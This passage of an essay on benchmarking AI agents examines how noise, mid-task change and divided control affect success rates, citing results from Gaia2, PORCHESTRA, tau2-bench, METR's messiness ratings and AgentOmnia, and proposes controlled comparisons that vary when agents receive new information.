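Froger and colleagues also ran Claude 4 Sonnet on the same 160 scenarios with different amounts of "noise", which included failing tools, tools whose required inputs had changed, and irrelevant messages. The model completed 31% of the scenarios with no noise, 35% with a little, 24% with the default amount and 8% with a lot. The rise from 31% to 35% is probably chance. The same model scored 28%, not 24%, at the default level in the benchmark's main results, so differences of a few points may mean little.

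The drop to 8% is too large to dismiss in this way. Since the requests stayed the same, the noise must have caused most of it. But noise isn't quite the same as dynamic complexity. An irrelevant email leaves the required acts unchanged, while a failed tool may add a step by forcing the agent to try again. Varying the irrelevant messages and the tool failures separately would show which caused the drop.

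### More recent results on Gaia2

A June 2026 archive of Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* has no entries later than September 2025. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) provide newer scores in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*. They tested systems on a subset of 128 scenarios, 32 of each type, while developing PORCHESTRA, a system in which a coordinating agent gives work to sub-agents. A sub-agent can pause at any point and ask the coordinator to change its goal or tools. AutoAgents, another system they tested, draws up its team and plan before the work begins.

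| Model and system | Execution | Search | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, single agent | 37.5 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoAgents | 21.9 | 53.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PORCHESTRA | 59.4 | 87.5 | 46.9 | 28.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, single agent | 50.0 | 84.4 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, AutoAgents | 25.0 | 46.9 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, PORCHESTRA | 56.3 | 90.6 | 31.3 | 37.5 |

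AutoAgents failed every Adaptability scenario with the two models in the table and with a third, DeepSeek-V3.2. With the first two, it scored lower than the single agent on every type of scenario, so its fixed plans don't fully explain the zeros. But it kept more than half of the single agent's score on Search and at least half on Execution with those models. The larger drop on Adaptability suggests that a plan made in advance is a particular handicap when circumstances change.

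The gap between Execution and Adaptability is less consistent. A single agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 37.5% on both, while one using Gemini-3-Flash scored 50% on Execution and 28% on Adaptability. With only 32 scenarios of each type, a score of 37.5% has a margin of error of about 17 points, so both results are compatible with a moderate drop in scores due to change. These models also weren't the strongest available in late 2026, and the leading ones may do considerably better.

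Feng and colleagues estimated the length of each task by the fewest actions in any successful run, so that one agent's unnecessary actions wouldn't count. They also grouped the Gaia2 tasks by how many outside events were still to come. PORCHESTRA's advantage over other systems grew with length, and its relative advantage was largest in the group with two events. But the researchers looked at length and events separately, and tasks with two events may also be longer. It would help to compare tasks of the same length with different numbers of events.

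Counting events also treats very different changes alike. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes eight kinds of novelty that test designers can introduce, including new objects, actions, rules and goals. A new rule may affect everything the agent does afterwards, but an event count would give it one point, the same as a new object that affects nothing.

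Feng and colleagues also tested PORCHESTRA by removing a sub-agent's access to a tool at a random moment. The system recovered 92% of the time, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. This test isolates one kind of change better than the Gaia2 scores do, but it mainly measures how well the system recovers. To measure how much the change adds to the task's demands, we would also need the success rate and number of steps on the same tasks without the interruption.

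### When a user also acts

*τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) contains customer service tasks in which a simulated customer can act as well as talk. In the telephone support tasks, for example, the agent may need the customer to change a setting on their phone. Agents did significantly worse when they had to work through the customer than when they controlled everything themselves.

Both versions can involve the same fault, which makes this a fairer comparison than one between different sets of tasks. But working through a customer adds steps as well as dependencies, because the agent has to explain what to do, wait for an answer and check whether the customer did it. The fall in success therefore reflects the combined effect of the extra communication and the loss of direct control.

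Gaia2 has a similar test in which other agents control the apps and the main agent must message them. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 28% of these scenarios, compared with 31% of the same set when it used the apps directly and without noise, a difference that could be chance. GPT-5 with high reasoning scored only 18% when it had to work through other agents. How much difficulty divided control adds to a task seems to depend on which model performs it.

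### Rating how messy a task is

Researchers can also rate existing tasks for features such as change, without building new versions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, rated tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether the environment changes during the work, whether mistakes are irreversible and whether resources are limited.

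Agents did worse on messier tasks than the time people needed would have predicted, so human time leaves out something that affects agents' performance. But agents were improving at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, so the results didn't suggest that progress was limited to tidy tasks.

We can't tell from the total score how much changing environments contribute, because a point for change counts the same as a point for irreversible mistakes. The tasks were also fairly tidy, averaging 3.2 points out of 16, with none above 8. The rating for change also depends on whether the rater sees the environment's script or only the instruction.

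### Building better comparisons without losing realism

Automatic generation could make controlled comparisons much easier. *AgentOmnia* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) generated 52,361 tasks in 5,018 simulated environments. Some tasks start from a graph showing which tools need the results of others, and some start from a program with branches and loops. Tasks are also labeled with eight difficulty factors, but several can apply to the same task, so success rates by factor wouldn't isolate the effect of any one. A generator that starts from a graph could, however, produce two tasks with the same steps but different dependencies between them.

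Change is harder to separate from the number of steps, but one way to do it is to vary when agents receive information. Suppose three agents receive the clerk's expense task. The first learns about the new spending limit in the original instruction. The second learns about it after pulling the claims but before comparing them with the limit, and the third after finishing the comparison.

The first two agents need to perform the same acts, so a difference between their results would come from having to notice the message and revise the plan. The third also has to redo the comparison, so its result would include the effect of the repeated work. To check whether the interruption itself affects the results, some agents could receive an irrelevant message at the same moment.

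However, more precisely controlled tasks may resemble ordinary work less. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their running-total task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where an agent may have many possible actions and more than one good plan. But they found that earlier mistakes led to later ones in more realistic benchmarks too, including GAIA and WebShop.

When Froger and colleagues tried to combine three or more capabilities in one scenario, the tasks became unnatural and it was no longer clear what they measured. They relied instead on the mix of capabilities found in everyday requests, which is more realistic but makes it harder to say why an agent failed.

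Designers also have to know the right response to every change they introduce so that they can score what the agent does. Gaia2's Time scenarios last no more than five minutes, and the agent's instructions largely determine how it should respond. The team making the mouse game spent months responding to changes when nobody knew the correct response.
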